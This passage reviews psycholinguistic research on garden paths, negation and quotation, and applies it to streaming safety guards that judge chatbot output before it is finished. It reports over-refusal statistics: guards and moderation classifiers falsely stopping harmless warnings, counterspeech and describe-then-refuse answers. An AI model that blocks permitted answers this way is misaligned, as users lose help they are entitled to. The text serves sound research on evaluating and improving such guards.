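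Most researchers long assumed that readers either fully repaired their first reading or failed to understand the sentence. Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested this by following each sentence with a question such as "Did Anna dress the baby?", to which the correct answer is no. Students read each sentence at their own pace, were told not to reread it, and then saw the question on a new screen. Their version of the sentence also had "that was small and cute" after "baby", which gave them more time to settle into the wrong reading.

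For comparison, the students also read versions that don't mislead. In one experiment, the clause about the baby spitting up on the bed came first and "while Anna dressed" came second. In another, a comma after "dressed" marked the end of that clause.

| Question | Version that doesn't mislead | Wrong "yes" after that version | Wrong "yes" after the garden path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Anna dress the baby? | Clauses reversed | 12.5% | 65.6% |
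| Did Anna dress the baby? | Comma added | 11.5% | 57.3% |
| Did Susan write the letter? | Clauses reversed | 49.0% | 75.0% |
| Did Susan write the letter? | Comma added | 41.7% | 71.9% |

Each question represents a group of 12 similar sentences. In the sentence about Susan, a letter falls off the table while she writes, so it's reasonable to guess that she was writing that letter. More than 40% of the students said so even when the grammar wasn't misleading. The sentence about Anna gives no reason for such a guess, because "Anna dressed" without an object means that she dressed herself. The gap of about 50 percentage points between the two versions is therefore hard to explain except as a remnant of the first reading. Only 16 students took part in each of these experiments, but the gap was large and appeared in both.

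Missing the second half of the sentence does not explain the students' errors. In another experiment, Christianson and colleagues used sentences in which a steak falls to the floor as Harry chews. When asked whether the steak had fallen, readers of the garden-path version answered wrongly about 12% of the time. When asked whether Harry had chewed the steak, they answered wrongly 62% of the time, compared with 49% when the clauses were reversed. Many readers apparently combined the correct reading of the second clause with the incorrect reading of the first. They also didn't notice the problem, and on a four-point scale were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

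Readers were more likely to keep their first reading if they had held it longer or if it was more plausible. In sentences about a man who hunts while a deer runs off, adding "that was brown and graceful" after "deer" raised the share of wrong answers from 20% to 38%, a bigger rise than in sentences without a garden path. When the deer ran into the woods, readers thought the man had hunted it in 36% of cases, compared with 21% when it paced in the zoo.

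### Good enough, or just hard to erase?

Christianson and colleagues attributed these errors to "good-enough processing", in which people don't always work out the full structure of a sentence but stop when they have an interpretation that seems to serve their purpose. Other common mistakes fit this account. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the question should have named Noah.

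Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) proposed that readers do complete the repair but fail to delete the first interpretation from memory. They tracked people's eyes over sentences such as "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself", where "himself" clashes with "mother". Readers slowed down at "himself", which they would do only if they had already made the mother the subject of "grew worried". But as Ceháková and Chromý explain, the slowdown doesn't show that readers completed the repair, because they could have found the right subject for the second clause without repairing the first.

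A more basic objection is that garden-path sentences may just be difficult. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) describes a Czech experiment in which garden paths led to more wrong answers even to questions about readings the sentence had never supported. Some of the errors may therefore reflect general confusion rather than the survival of one particular reading. In an English experiment that Frances also reviews, readers spent no longer on the critical words before correct answers than before wrong ones, which counts against the idea that correct answers come from a more complete repair. Among 531 works citing the 2002 paper that set out the theory, Frances found 21 that tested its main claims on healthy adults, and judged the evidence mixed.

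Quite possibly, each explanation is right some of the time. Ceháková and Chromý ran four experiments in Czech, some with open questions instead of yes-or-no ones. People usually built a coherent and correct interpretation, but sometimes they kept two incompatible ones or had no coherent one. The error rate also depends heavily on the type of sentence. In earlier studies that they summarise, people answered about 80% of questions correctly after "The publisher called up the editor and the author refused", but only about 20% after sentences that begin "The player tossed the ball interfered".

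How readers revise also depends on their task. One experiment in Frances's review used sentences in which an old man heads for the bank and then turns out to have a long way to swim. Readers reliably learned to associate "bank" with rivers when the clue about swimming came before the word, but when it came afterwards, they did so only if their task made them think about the sentence's meaning. People who label texts for harm have to think about meaning, which gives some reason to hope that they revise more thoroughly than people who merely read.

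### Surprise and the cost of changing one's mind

Wrong turns also show up in reading times, and here researchers can compare people with language models directly. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

Here $w_t$ is the word at position $t$, and $w_{<t}$ is the sequence of words before it. With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability one sixteenth has a surprisal of 4 bits. Researchers can calculate surprisal for any text by getting these probabilities from a language model.

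According to surprisal theory, the time it takes to process a word is proportional to its surprisal, which is higher for less likely words. If this were true of every kind of difficulty, changing one's interpretation would take no extra time beyond that predicted by the surprisal of the words. The theory does fairly well on ordinary text, where surprisal from language models predicts which words people read slowly. It also has some success with brain responses. *Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) found that surprisal from the language model GPT-3 explained several known effects on the N400, a brain response to words.

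Garden-path sentences are harder for the theory to explain. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. Participants read sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which somebody fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity. Without those two words, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words.

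Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified comparison with a language model. For GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the ambiguity raised the surprisal of those words by about 4 bits. In ordinary text, each extra bit goes with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. To predict 300 milliseconds at this rate, the ambiguity would have to add 150 bits, making the words about $10^{45}$ times less likely. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) had already found that surprisal predicts that garden paths slow readers down, but greatly underestimates by how much and doesn't predict which types slow them down most.

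One possible explanation is that a language model keeps several interpretations in play while a person commits to one. The probability of the next word is an average over interpretations $s$ of the words so far, weighted by how likely each one is:

$$p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = \sum_s p(w_t \mid s, w_{<t})\; P(s \mid w_{<t})$$

Suppose the wrong interpretation has a weight of 95% and gives "remained" a probability of 0.0001, while the right one has a weight of 5% and gives it 0.05. The weighted average is about 0.0026, or 8.6 bits of surprisal. A reader who has dropped the right interpretation is left with 0.0001, or 13.3 bits. These invented numbers show the difficulty, because the extra 4.7 bits would add only about 9 milliseconds of reading time.

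Timkey and colleagues tested the explanation with models that build explicit grammatical analyses of a sentence and can keep from one to 1,000 of them at each word. Keeping fewer analyses increased the predicted delay, but it was still far shorter than readers' actual delay, even when the researchers removed every analysis that fitted the correct reading. They conclude that the full delay probably involves something besides surprise, such as the work of rebuilding the sentence.

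The opposite view, that surprisal alone explains garden-path delays, has not been refuted. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that language models given additional training on garden-path sentences can match people's delays on garden paths and ordinary text through surprisal alone. But that training fitted the models to human reading times, so the result shows that such a model is possible without establishing that people read this way. The paper also raises the question of what evidence could prove surprisal theory wrong.

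Surprisal is a poor guide to late reversals in predicted harm because it measures how unexpected a word is, not how much the word changes the meaning of the preceding text. An unusual name may be very surprising without changing the harm forecast, while a common word like "not" can reverse it. Low surprisal also doesn't guarantee that human readers will revise easily, since they can be delayed for a long time at a word with only a few bits of surprisal and still be left with a lasting misunderstanding.

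### Corrections that leave a trace

Readers initially misread a garden-path sentence, but they can understand a harmful tip correctly before reaching a warning at the end. The warning then changes what they should believe. Psychologists have found that first impressions persist in this case too, and call this the continued influence of corrected information.

In an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a closet contained paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the correction came with another cause for the fire. In later work by the same researchers, people read stories that corrected what an earlier expression had referred to. The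 correct referent was less active in their minds than in the minds of people who read a consistent story. Christianson and colleagues cite this later work as a parallel to their own results.

The effect seems to be small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky combined the results of many such experiments in 2020 and found that corrections remove most of the influence of misinformation, but not all of it.

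So a few readers of the grout-cleaning tip might still believe after finishing the text that bleach and vinegar work well together. The warning is probably relatively effective because it gives a reason (chlorine gas) and a safe alternative (one cleaner at a time). A bare "don't do this" might correct the mistaken idea less fully. A text can therefore deserve the label "safe" and still have a small harmful effect on some readers.

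### What carries over to a classifier

People extract meaning and form moral reactions well before a sentence ends, so it's reasonable to expect useful evidence in a prefix. A guard may still miss that evidence or weigh it incorrectly. The experiments also used sentences that researchers had designed to become clear at a particular word, which ordinary sentences do less reliably.

If annotators' first readings persist, their final labels may be slightly biased towards whatever the opening suggested. Suppose 100 texts give dangerous advice and retract it in the last sentence, and a guard flags all of them halfway through. If annotators revise completely, they label all 100 safe, and all 100 flags are false positives. If the opening still influences their judgment and they label 15 of the texts harmful, 15 of the flags appear correct. Early prediction would then look more accurate than it is,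 and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to give retractions too little weight.

None of the experiments above asked people to label texts for harm, so the size of this bias is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by changing the order, as Christianson and colleagues did with their garden paths. One group of annotators would see the warning before the tip, and another would see the tip first. If the second group labelled more texts harmful, part of the difference would probably come from the first impression, though annotators might also have good reasons to prefer texts that warn first.

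Unlike most of these readers, annotators who doubt a first impression can go back and check it against the text. Merely having the whole sentence on the screen may not be enough to prevent misreadings. When Christianson and colleagues showed the hunting sentences one word at a time, 48% of answers after plausible garden paths were wrong, compared with 26% after the control sentences. When other students saw each sentence whole, the figures were 36% and 14%. They made fewer mistakes overall, but the garden path still added about 22 percentage points to the error rate. However, these students had instructions not to reread.

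A reader's early reaction is provisional, and the next sentence can easily correct it. A streaming guard that stops a text prevents that correction. The developer also can't tell from the guard's records whether the stop was a mistake, because the stopped text has no ending to judge.

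## When does a negation come too late?

A guard can wrongly stop a text because it misinterpreted the words it had, or because the words that would have shown the text to be harmless had not yet appeared. Negation shows the difference, because a word such as "not" or "never" reverses what a sentence recommends and can come before or after the dangerous part.

### Misread or missing

In "Do not give the dog chocolate" and "It isn't safe to leave a candle burning overnight", the negation comes before the dangerous act. A guard that flags either sentence at its last word has all the text it needs, so it has misinterpreted the sentence.

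In "Give the dog chocolate under no circumstances" and "Leaving candles burning overnight is a good idea for nobody", the negation comes last. Up to "chocolate" and "idea", these sentences are identical to ones that give bad advice, and a classifier that has read only that far can't use the negation.

Training can remove the error a guard makes when the negation has already appeared, but not all of the error when the negation may still be to come. After "Do not give the dog chocolate", the ideal forecast is close to 0, so a score of 0.7 is wrong. After "Give the dog chocolate", 0.7 may be the ideal forecast, and no classifier can remove the error that remains.

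When a guard wrongly flags an unfinished sentence, a developer can usually find out why by giving the same guard the finished sentence. If the guard still flags it, the guard misread the sentence. If not, the guard probably made the error because the ending was missing. The guard that blocked "how to overdose" in Wang and colleagues' example could have made either mistake, depending on whether the text had already mentioned prevention.

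### Do people take in "not" straight away?

People can also be slow to apply a negation they have already read. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) showed people simple sentences in three parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and asked them to judge each one true or false. They recorded the brain's response to the last part at roughly the time of the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word is hard to relate to its context.

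| Sentence | True or false? | Are the two nouns related? | N400-like response to the last noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird | True | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is a vehicle | False | No | Larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird | False | Yes | Smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle | True | No | Larger |

The response depended on how the nouns were related, not on whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people first understand the statement without its negation ("a sparrow is a vehicle") and only then deny it.

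However, hardly anyone would say that a sparrow is not a vehicle, because nobody thinks it is one. People normally use negation to reject something a listener might believe. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, tested whether this explained the delay. They used 240 sets of sentences, half with a natural negation, such as "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous", and half with an odd one, such as "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous". Both examples are true, but when students rated the naturalness of true negated sentences on a five-point scale, the natural ones averaged 3.9 and the odd ones 1.9.

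Another 24 students then read the sentences word by word, without having to judge whether they were true. When the negation was natural, false words such as "safe" in "scuba-diving isn't very safe" produced a larger N400 than true ones, as they did in sentences without a negation. When the negation was odd, true and false words produced similar responses. So readers can apply "not" within about 400 milliseconds of the word it affects, at least when there is a reason to use it.

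Later results are mixed. In *Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* (2008), Lüdtke and colleagues followed sentences such as "In front of the tower there is no ghost" with a picture. Negation affected the N400 to the picture only when the picture came after a delay of 1,500 milliseconds. In *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of invented words. There was a good reason for the negation in sentences such as "A crilge is not a fish", which could correct a wrong guess, but the N400 still didn't reflect it.

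The safest conclusion is that people can use a negation immediately but don't always do so, and that associations between words strongly influence their first response. Most warnings are of the favourable kind, since people write "do not mix bleach with vinegar" because someone might. None of these experiments tested late negation, because the word "not" always came before the word or picture to which the researchers measured responses, so any delay was in comprehension.

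### Language models and negation

In 2023, Truong and colleagues found that GPT-type models were insensitive to negation, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). Larger models did no better or even worse, unless they had also been trained to follow instructions.

Recent open models still make errors that resemble Fischler and colleagues' result. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, one with a negation and one without, and checked which of two answers each model gave the higher probability. For "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the two answers might be "mammal", which is correct, and "frog". The models' choices were correct for 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation, but for only 45% to 58% of those with one, where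 guessing would give 50%.

In at least 95% of pairs, adding the negation made the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one, so the models were not simply ignoring it. But the shift was often too small to make the right answer the more likely of the two. Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to later layers of the models, which promoted words associated with the negated word. When the researchers blocked part of the processing in those layers, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%.

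Newer and stronger models can also fail. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" They counted how often a model that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%, and the range across all eight models was 37% to 71%. The models were more likely to repeat an answer they had been confident about. But Nieuwland and Kuperberg's objection applies here too, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model may treat the "not" as a slip.

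*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles made up of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", along with instructions on how to interpret "not". One interpretation treats a claim as false if nobody can prove it. The same Claude model (Claude Sonnet 5) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% under all four interpretations, while three older open models scored between 31% and 74%. The strongest models can evidently follow even complicated negations, but not reliably when a familiar answer is available.

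Guard models are usually much smaller, since they have to keep pace with the chatbot. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about moral dilemmas, worded as "They should" or "They should not" do something. Four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with 76% of the positive proposals and 77% of the negative ones. On average, the word "not" made almost no difference to how often they disagreed. Elkins and Chun warn that forcing a model to agree or disagree exaggerates the problem, because some of the answers were really refusals or hedges. The models also weren't classifying harm, though a guard has to make a similar forced choice.

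### How guards handle finished text

Less evidence exists on how guard models themselves handle negation. *GLiGuard* (2026) found that its guard's false alarms came mainly from trigger words in harmless contexts. General-purpose models used to classify hate speech show a similar weakness. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama-3 misclassified 37% of the harmless negated sentences in one test collection, and Flan-T5 misclassified 22%.

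Guards are also sensitive to wording in general. When *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) paraphrased texts without changing their meaning, between 36% and 75% of six guards' confident "unsafe" labels flipped, compared with less than 1% of their confident "safe" labels. The experiment didn't test negation, but a guard that depends so heavily on particular words is unlikely to handle "not" well.

Wang and colleagues tested versions of Qwen3Guard on sensitive but harmless requests and counted how often the user was refused an answer. Their results give a rough idea of how much comprehension matters for streaming guards.

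| Guard | Parameters | What it reads | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, full text | 0.6 billion | Prompt and finished response | 17.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.6 billion | Prompt and response so far | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 8 billion | Prompt and response so far | 11.4% |

The small streaming guard refused more often than the small guard that read the full text, as one would expect if the missing text mattered. But the large streaming guard refused less often than the small full-text guard, so many of the small streaming guard's false stops were avoidable without seeing the ending.

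Streaming guards also tend to stop texts early. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 responses. Two streaming guards, including Qwen3Guard, often intervened before that token, which the paper interprets as a sign that they react to keywords. But all 300 responses did become unsafe, so the guards could also have intervened early because they predicted the harm correctly.

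### When the verb comes last

English usually puts "not" before the main verb, so a reader of "Do not mix bleach with vinegar" learns at the second word that this is a warning. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the clause and attaches the negation to it:

*Hyōhakuzai to su o mazenaide kudasai.*
bleach / and / vinegar / (object marker) / mix-not / please
"Please do not mix bleach and vinegar."

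The sentence is the same through *maze-*, the stem of the verb "mix", whether it recommends the mixture or warns against it, and differs only in the next few syllables.

| What follows *hyōhakuzai to su o maze-* | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *-te kudasai* | Please mix bleach and vinegar |
| *-naide kudasai* | Please do not mix bleach and vinegar |
| *-ru to* | If you mix bleach and vinegar, … |

Korean prohibitions, like Japanese ones, put the verb stem before the "don't". A guard that scores every token might flag the Japanese stem *maze-* ("mix") and block a harmless warning. A well-calibrated guard would give the stem an intermediate score, because the syllables that decide the meaning come next.

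The delay is short, though, because the negation follows the verb stem almost immediately. Before the verb, the sentence names two products without recommending anything, so a guard loses nothing by waiting for the end of the sentence. Writers can also signal a negation in advance with the adverb *kesshite* ("never"), which normally requires a negative verb later in the clause.

### Does Qwen3Guard do worse in Japanese and Korean?

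If word order matters, a streaming guard should fall further behind a full-text guard in Japanese and Korean than in English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores by language for both versions of its guard, which allows a rough check. The table shows how many points (out of 100) the streaming version scores below the full-text version when controversial texts count as unsafe. A negative number means the streaming version scored higher.

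| Language | Responses, 0.6 billion parameters | Responses, 4 billion | Responses, 8 billion | Prompts, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| French | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Chinese | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 10.6 |
| Arabic | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Japanese | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Korean | 5.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

At 8 billion parameters, the results for responses fit the prediction, with losses of 3.9 points in Japanese and 3.3 in Korean, compared with 1.8 in English. The gap is larger in the smallest model, but Arabic, which normally puts negation before the verb, also loses 4.4 points there. At 4 billion parameters the pattern disappears, and English loses slightly more than either Japanese or Korean.

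The scores for prompts are a more serious problem for the word-order explanation. The streaming version reads a prompt to the end before judging it, so no negation can come too late. Yet the largest model still loses 7.4 points in Japanese and even more in Chinese, even though Chinese puts negation before the verb. These scores come from a different test collection, so the losses aren't directly comparable with those for responses. But they show that the streaming version can be weaker in some languages for reasons unrelated to missing text.

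Training data could be one of those reasons. The Qwen team produced much of its multilingual data by machine translation, and the quality may vary by language. A shortage of examples is not an obvious explanation, since Korean made up 9.9% of the full-text version's training data and Japanese 4.8%, compared with about 3% each for French, Spanish and Italian, which lose less at 8 billion parameters. But the report doesn't give these shares for the streaming version.

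This is weak evidence that word order harms early prediction. F1 also combines false stops with missed harm, and only false stops would point to a late negation. A better test would use the same warnings in English and Japanese and count how often a guard stops the Japanese version between the verb stem and the negation.

### "If", "unless" and "never do this"

English also has late reversals. Conditions in English often come after the advice they limit, and a writer in any language can retract a whole sentence in the next one.

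| Text so far | What follows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "You can take another dose after an hour" | "if your doctor has told you to." | Makes risky advice acceptable |
| "I'll keep your photos private" | "unless you stop paying me." | Turns a promise into a threat |
| "Pull the plug out with wet hands." | "Never do this." | Turns an instruction into a warning |

Suppose 100 answers contain the words about another dose, and in 30 of them the condition about the doctor follows. A guard that stops all 100 after "hour" makes 30 false stops. It could avoid all 30 by waiting a few more tokens for the sentence to end.

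Waiting for the end of the sentence doesn't help in the wet-hands example, because the retraction is in a new sentence. A buffer that holds back more than one sentence would catch this retraction but not one that comes a paragraph later.

Late negations are somewhat predictable. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained a simple classifier on about 6,000 Wikipedia examples to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation. It did better than chance, which is some evidence that a prefix can contain hints of a coming retraction.

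But predicting a negation is much easier than predicting what it will negate. Tan and Blanco cite earlier counts in which more than a quarter of sentences in books and conversations contain a negation, and few of these can be retractions. Adding "Don't worry, it's perfectly safe" after the advice about the plug makes the text more harmful, even though the addition contains a negation.

How much a guard can predict early also depends on the order in which the writer puts the information. "If your doctor has told you to, you can take another dose after an hour" gives the same advice as the version with the condition at the end, but the guard reaches the condition before the dose. Japanese normally puts conditions before the advice they limit, even though its negations come late.

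## How do quotation and reported speech mislead an early judgment?

A writer can repeat a dangerous or hateful sentence without agreeing with it. To recognise this, a reader has to know who said it and what the writer thinks of it, and both may become clear only after the quotation. Until then, the quotation can look just like the writer's own opinion.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to whole claims. Someone who calls a vaccine dangerous uses the claim, while someone who criticises others for calling it dangerous only mentions it. Replies that challenge hateful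 or false statements, known as counterspeech, often have to mention those statements, as do news reports, court documents and history lessons.

A writer can report someone's words and also endorse them. "My doctor says you can skip the tablets at weekends" attributes the advice to a doctor and also recommends it. A guard therefore has to identify both who is speaking and whether the writer agrees, including when the speaker is a fictional character.

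### When the speaker comes last

English writers can name the speaker before or after the reported words, and journalists often do it after. These four invented texts are all safe when finished, but they differ in how much information a guard has seen by the time the dangerous advice is complete.

| Text | What the guard knows once the advice is complete |
|---|---|
| Diabetics can stop their insulin once they feel well, said a healer who was later convicted of manslaughter. | The advice |
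| "Diabetics can stop their insulin once they feel well," said a healer who was later convicted of manslaughter. | The advice, and that these are probably someone else's words |
| A healer said that diabetics could stop their insulin once they felt well. He was later convicted of manslaughter. | The advice and who gave it |
| A healer who was later convicted of manslaughter said that diabetics could stop their insulin once they felt well. | The advice, who gave it and a strong hint that it was wrong |

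Without quotation marks, the prefix up to "well" is identical to one that gives the advice in earnest, so even an ideal forecaster couldn't tell the two apart from the response alone. Quotation marks help, but writers also quote people they agree with, and Gligorić and colleagues note that informal writers online often omit them.

Three of the four versions mention the conviction by the end of the sentence, so a guard that waits until then can take it into account. But a quotation can also run for a whole paragraph before the writer names the speaker. The user's prompt can sometimes supply the missing context. If the user asked what the healer had told his patients, a guard that reads the prompt has good evidence that the response is reporting his words.

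### How HateCheck tested quoted hate

Classifiers have often misjudged quotations even when given the whole text, so missing words can't explain every error. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) exposed this with a set of tests in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people from 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One interviewee said that moderation systems flag people who quote an abuser to call the abuser out.

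From the interviews and earlier research, the team listed 59 abilities that a hate speech classifier might need. They kept 29 that they could test with short, unambiguous English texts. Eighteen of the tests use hateful texts, such as "I hate immigrants", and the other 11 use harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Most texts come from templates with a gap for one of seven groups, such as women or Muslims.

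Five annotators labelled each text. If fewer than four of them agreed with the intended label, the team discarded the text and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 texts. The team then tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of BERT, an early language model. Each version of BERT was trained on a different collection of tweets.

| Error | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
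|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Flags counterspeech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Flags counterspeech that refers to hate without quoting it | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| Misses hateful texts | 25% | 35% | 11% | 91% |

SiftNinja made few false alarms mainly because it flagged hardly anything. The other three classifiers flagged most of the harmless texts, although these average only about nine words and the classifiers were given them in full. In the published examples, the hateful words come after a sign that they are being quoted, as in "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful". The errors occurred on complete texts, so waiting for more words would not have prevented them.

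Röttger and colleagues suspected gaps in the training data and suggested adding more counterspeech and negated hate. The labels may also be part of the cause. According to Gligorić and colleagues, researchers usually collect such data by searching for keywords and then ask annotators whether a text contains hateful language. A text that only quotes hateful language still contains it, so annotators may label it hateful, and a classifier trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

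### Do newer models tell the difference?

Gligorić and colleagues tested GPT-4 on harmful statements and the replies people wrote to counter them. One reply, for example, repeated the false claim that a vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy" in order to say that it was inaccurate. When asked whether a reply used or merely mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of replies to hate speech and 23% of replies to misinformation.

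GPT-4 did better when asked directly whether the reply was itself hateful or false, with false positive rates of 9% and 10%. It wrongly flagged 16% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, compared with 5% of the others.

Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. The difference was similar for replies to hate speech, but judging by the percentages, only seven of those replies had quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues had expected more errors on replies with quotation marks, because people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when the writer disagreed forcefully, with words such as "lies" or "fake".

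Many of these errors were avoidable. The researchers gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention and some examples, told it that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, and had it reason step by step. False positives fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The share of harmful statements GPT-4 caught fell by only about 2 percentage points in each case.

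In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four newer models on HateCheck in September 2026. Each averaged between 95% and 97% accuracy across hateful and harmless texts. But one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate in order to denounce it. Perspective had wrongly flagged about 146 of the same texts in 2020. HateCheck has been public for years, though, so some of its texts may have been in the newer models' training data.

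MiniMax's explanations show that it recognised the quotations. In one case it judged the text hateful for repeating a derogatory phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". It treated repeating the phrase as hateful in itself, which is a stricter rule than HateCheck's. Its confidence scores would give an operator little warning, since it reported at least 90% confidence in 84% of all its errors on HateCheck.

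Quotation also seems to cause only a modest share of false alarms in commercial moderation. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five services and examined 928 of their false alarms by hand. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. For four of the five, neutral sentences that merely named a group accounted for 15% or more. These shares depend on how much counterspeech the test data contained, so they aren't error rates.

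A slur can express pride when a member of the group says it and contempt when an outsider uses the same words, and some texts never reveal who is speaking. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None of the models reliably agreed with annotators from the communities concerned. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

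Gligorić and colleagues' instructions succeeded on a different task. A reply that calls a claim inaccurate contains evidence that the writer rejects it, and instructions can teach a model to use that evidence. A post with a reclaimed slur may contain no evidence of how the writer means the slur, in which case neither instructions nor reading to the end helps.

### Answers that repeat a request before declining it

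A chatbot can also mislead a guard by repeating what its user said. Asked how to get into a neighbour's house without a key, it might reply:

*You want to open your neighbour's front door while they are away. I can't help with that. If you are locked out of your own home, a locksmith can let you in.*

An answer may describe a burglary in its first sentence and refuse to help only afterwards. In the model card hosted by FriendliAI, Yu and colleagues list such "describe-then-refuse" answers as a known weakness of SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence guard. They warn that SentGuard may block these refusals even when the operator has set it to let through prefixes it labels "uncertain".

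Such a false stop usually does the user little harm, because the chatbot wasn't going to give the instructions anyway. But the user loses the explanation and any useful alternative, which could be a helpline number if the request was about self-harm.

Guards designed for finished text can be especially bad at judging unfinished answers. Yu and colleagues tested several of them on answers that include the chatbot's reasoning, checking after every sentence. Qwen3Guard's full-text version and WildGuard each flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. On the finished answers, all three had F1 scores above 90 out of 100. A likely reason for the early errors is that chatbots often discuss a dangerous request in their reasoning before choosing how to respond.

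But the missing ending can't be the whole explanation, because the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged only 13% of the same safe answers. It also detected fewer unsafe answers within two sentences, 37% compared with 52% for the full-text version.

Chatbot developers can make replies easier for the guard to classify by putting the refusal first. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting refusals to open with a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist you with that request". OpenAI guidance quoted in *SpecEval* (2025) recommends keeping most refusals to about a sentence, which leaves little room to repeat the request.

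In an example from *SpecEval*, an older Claude model declines to write a phishing message and then describes at length what is wrong with the scheme. A guard checking this answer processes the refusal before the description. An early refusal should considerably lower the guard's forecast of harm, although a chatbot can decline and then give the instructions anyway.

### Predicting the rest before blocking

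Wang and colleagues built FreoStream to prevent false stops, such as stopping at "overdose" in a passage about preventing overdoses. A small streaming guard checks every token. When it flags one, a second version of the guard, trained to reason, writes a short summary of how the answer will probably continue and assesses whether the whole answer would be safe. FreoStream blocks the answer only if both versions classify it as unsafe.

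In the overdose example, the summary might predict advice on safe doses, so the passage could continue. FreoStream's forecast is much cruder than one based on rollouts, because it predicts a single continuation and can't show how likely the alternatives are.

To create training examples, Wang and colleagues ran a larger streaming guard over finished answers and cut each answer off where the guard raised an alarm. GPT-4o predicted the rest from the text before the cut. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each prediction with the real continuation, and the team discarded poor matches. This filter probably removed many of the surprising endings, which matter most for late reversals.

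The table adds FreoStream and a second chatbot to the earlier comparison of Qwen3Guard versions on sensitive but harmless requests. The rates are averages over four test sets of requests likely to cause false alarms, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

| Guard | Parameters | What it reads | Refused, GPT-4o answering | Refused, DeepSeek-R1 answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.6 billion | Response so far | 28.4% | 19.4% |
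| Qwen3Guard, full text | 0.6 billion | Finished response | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 8 billion | Response so far | 11.4% | 11.3% |
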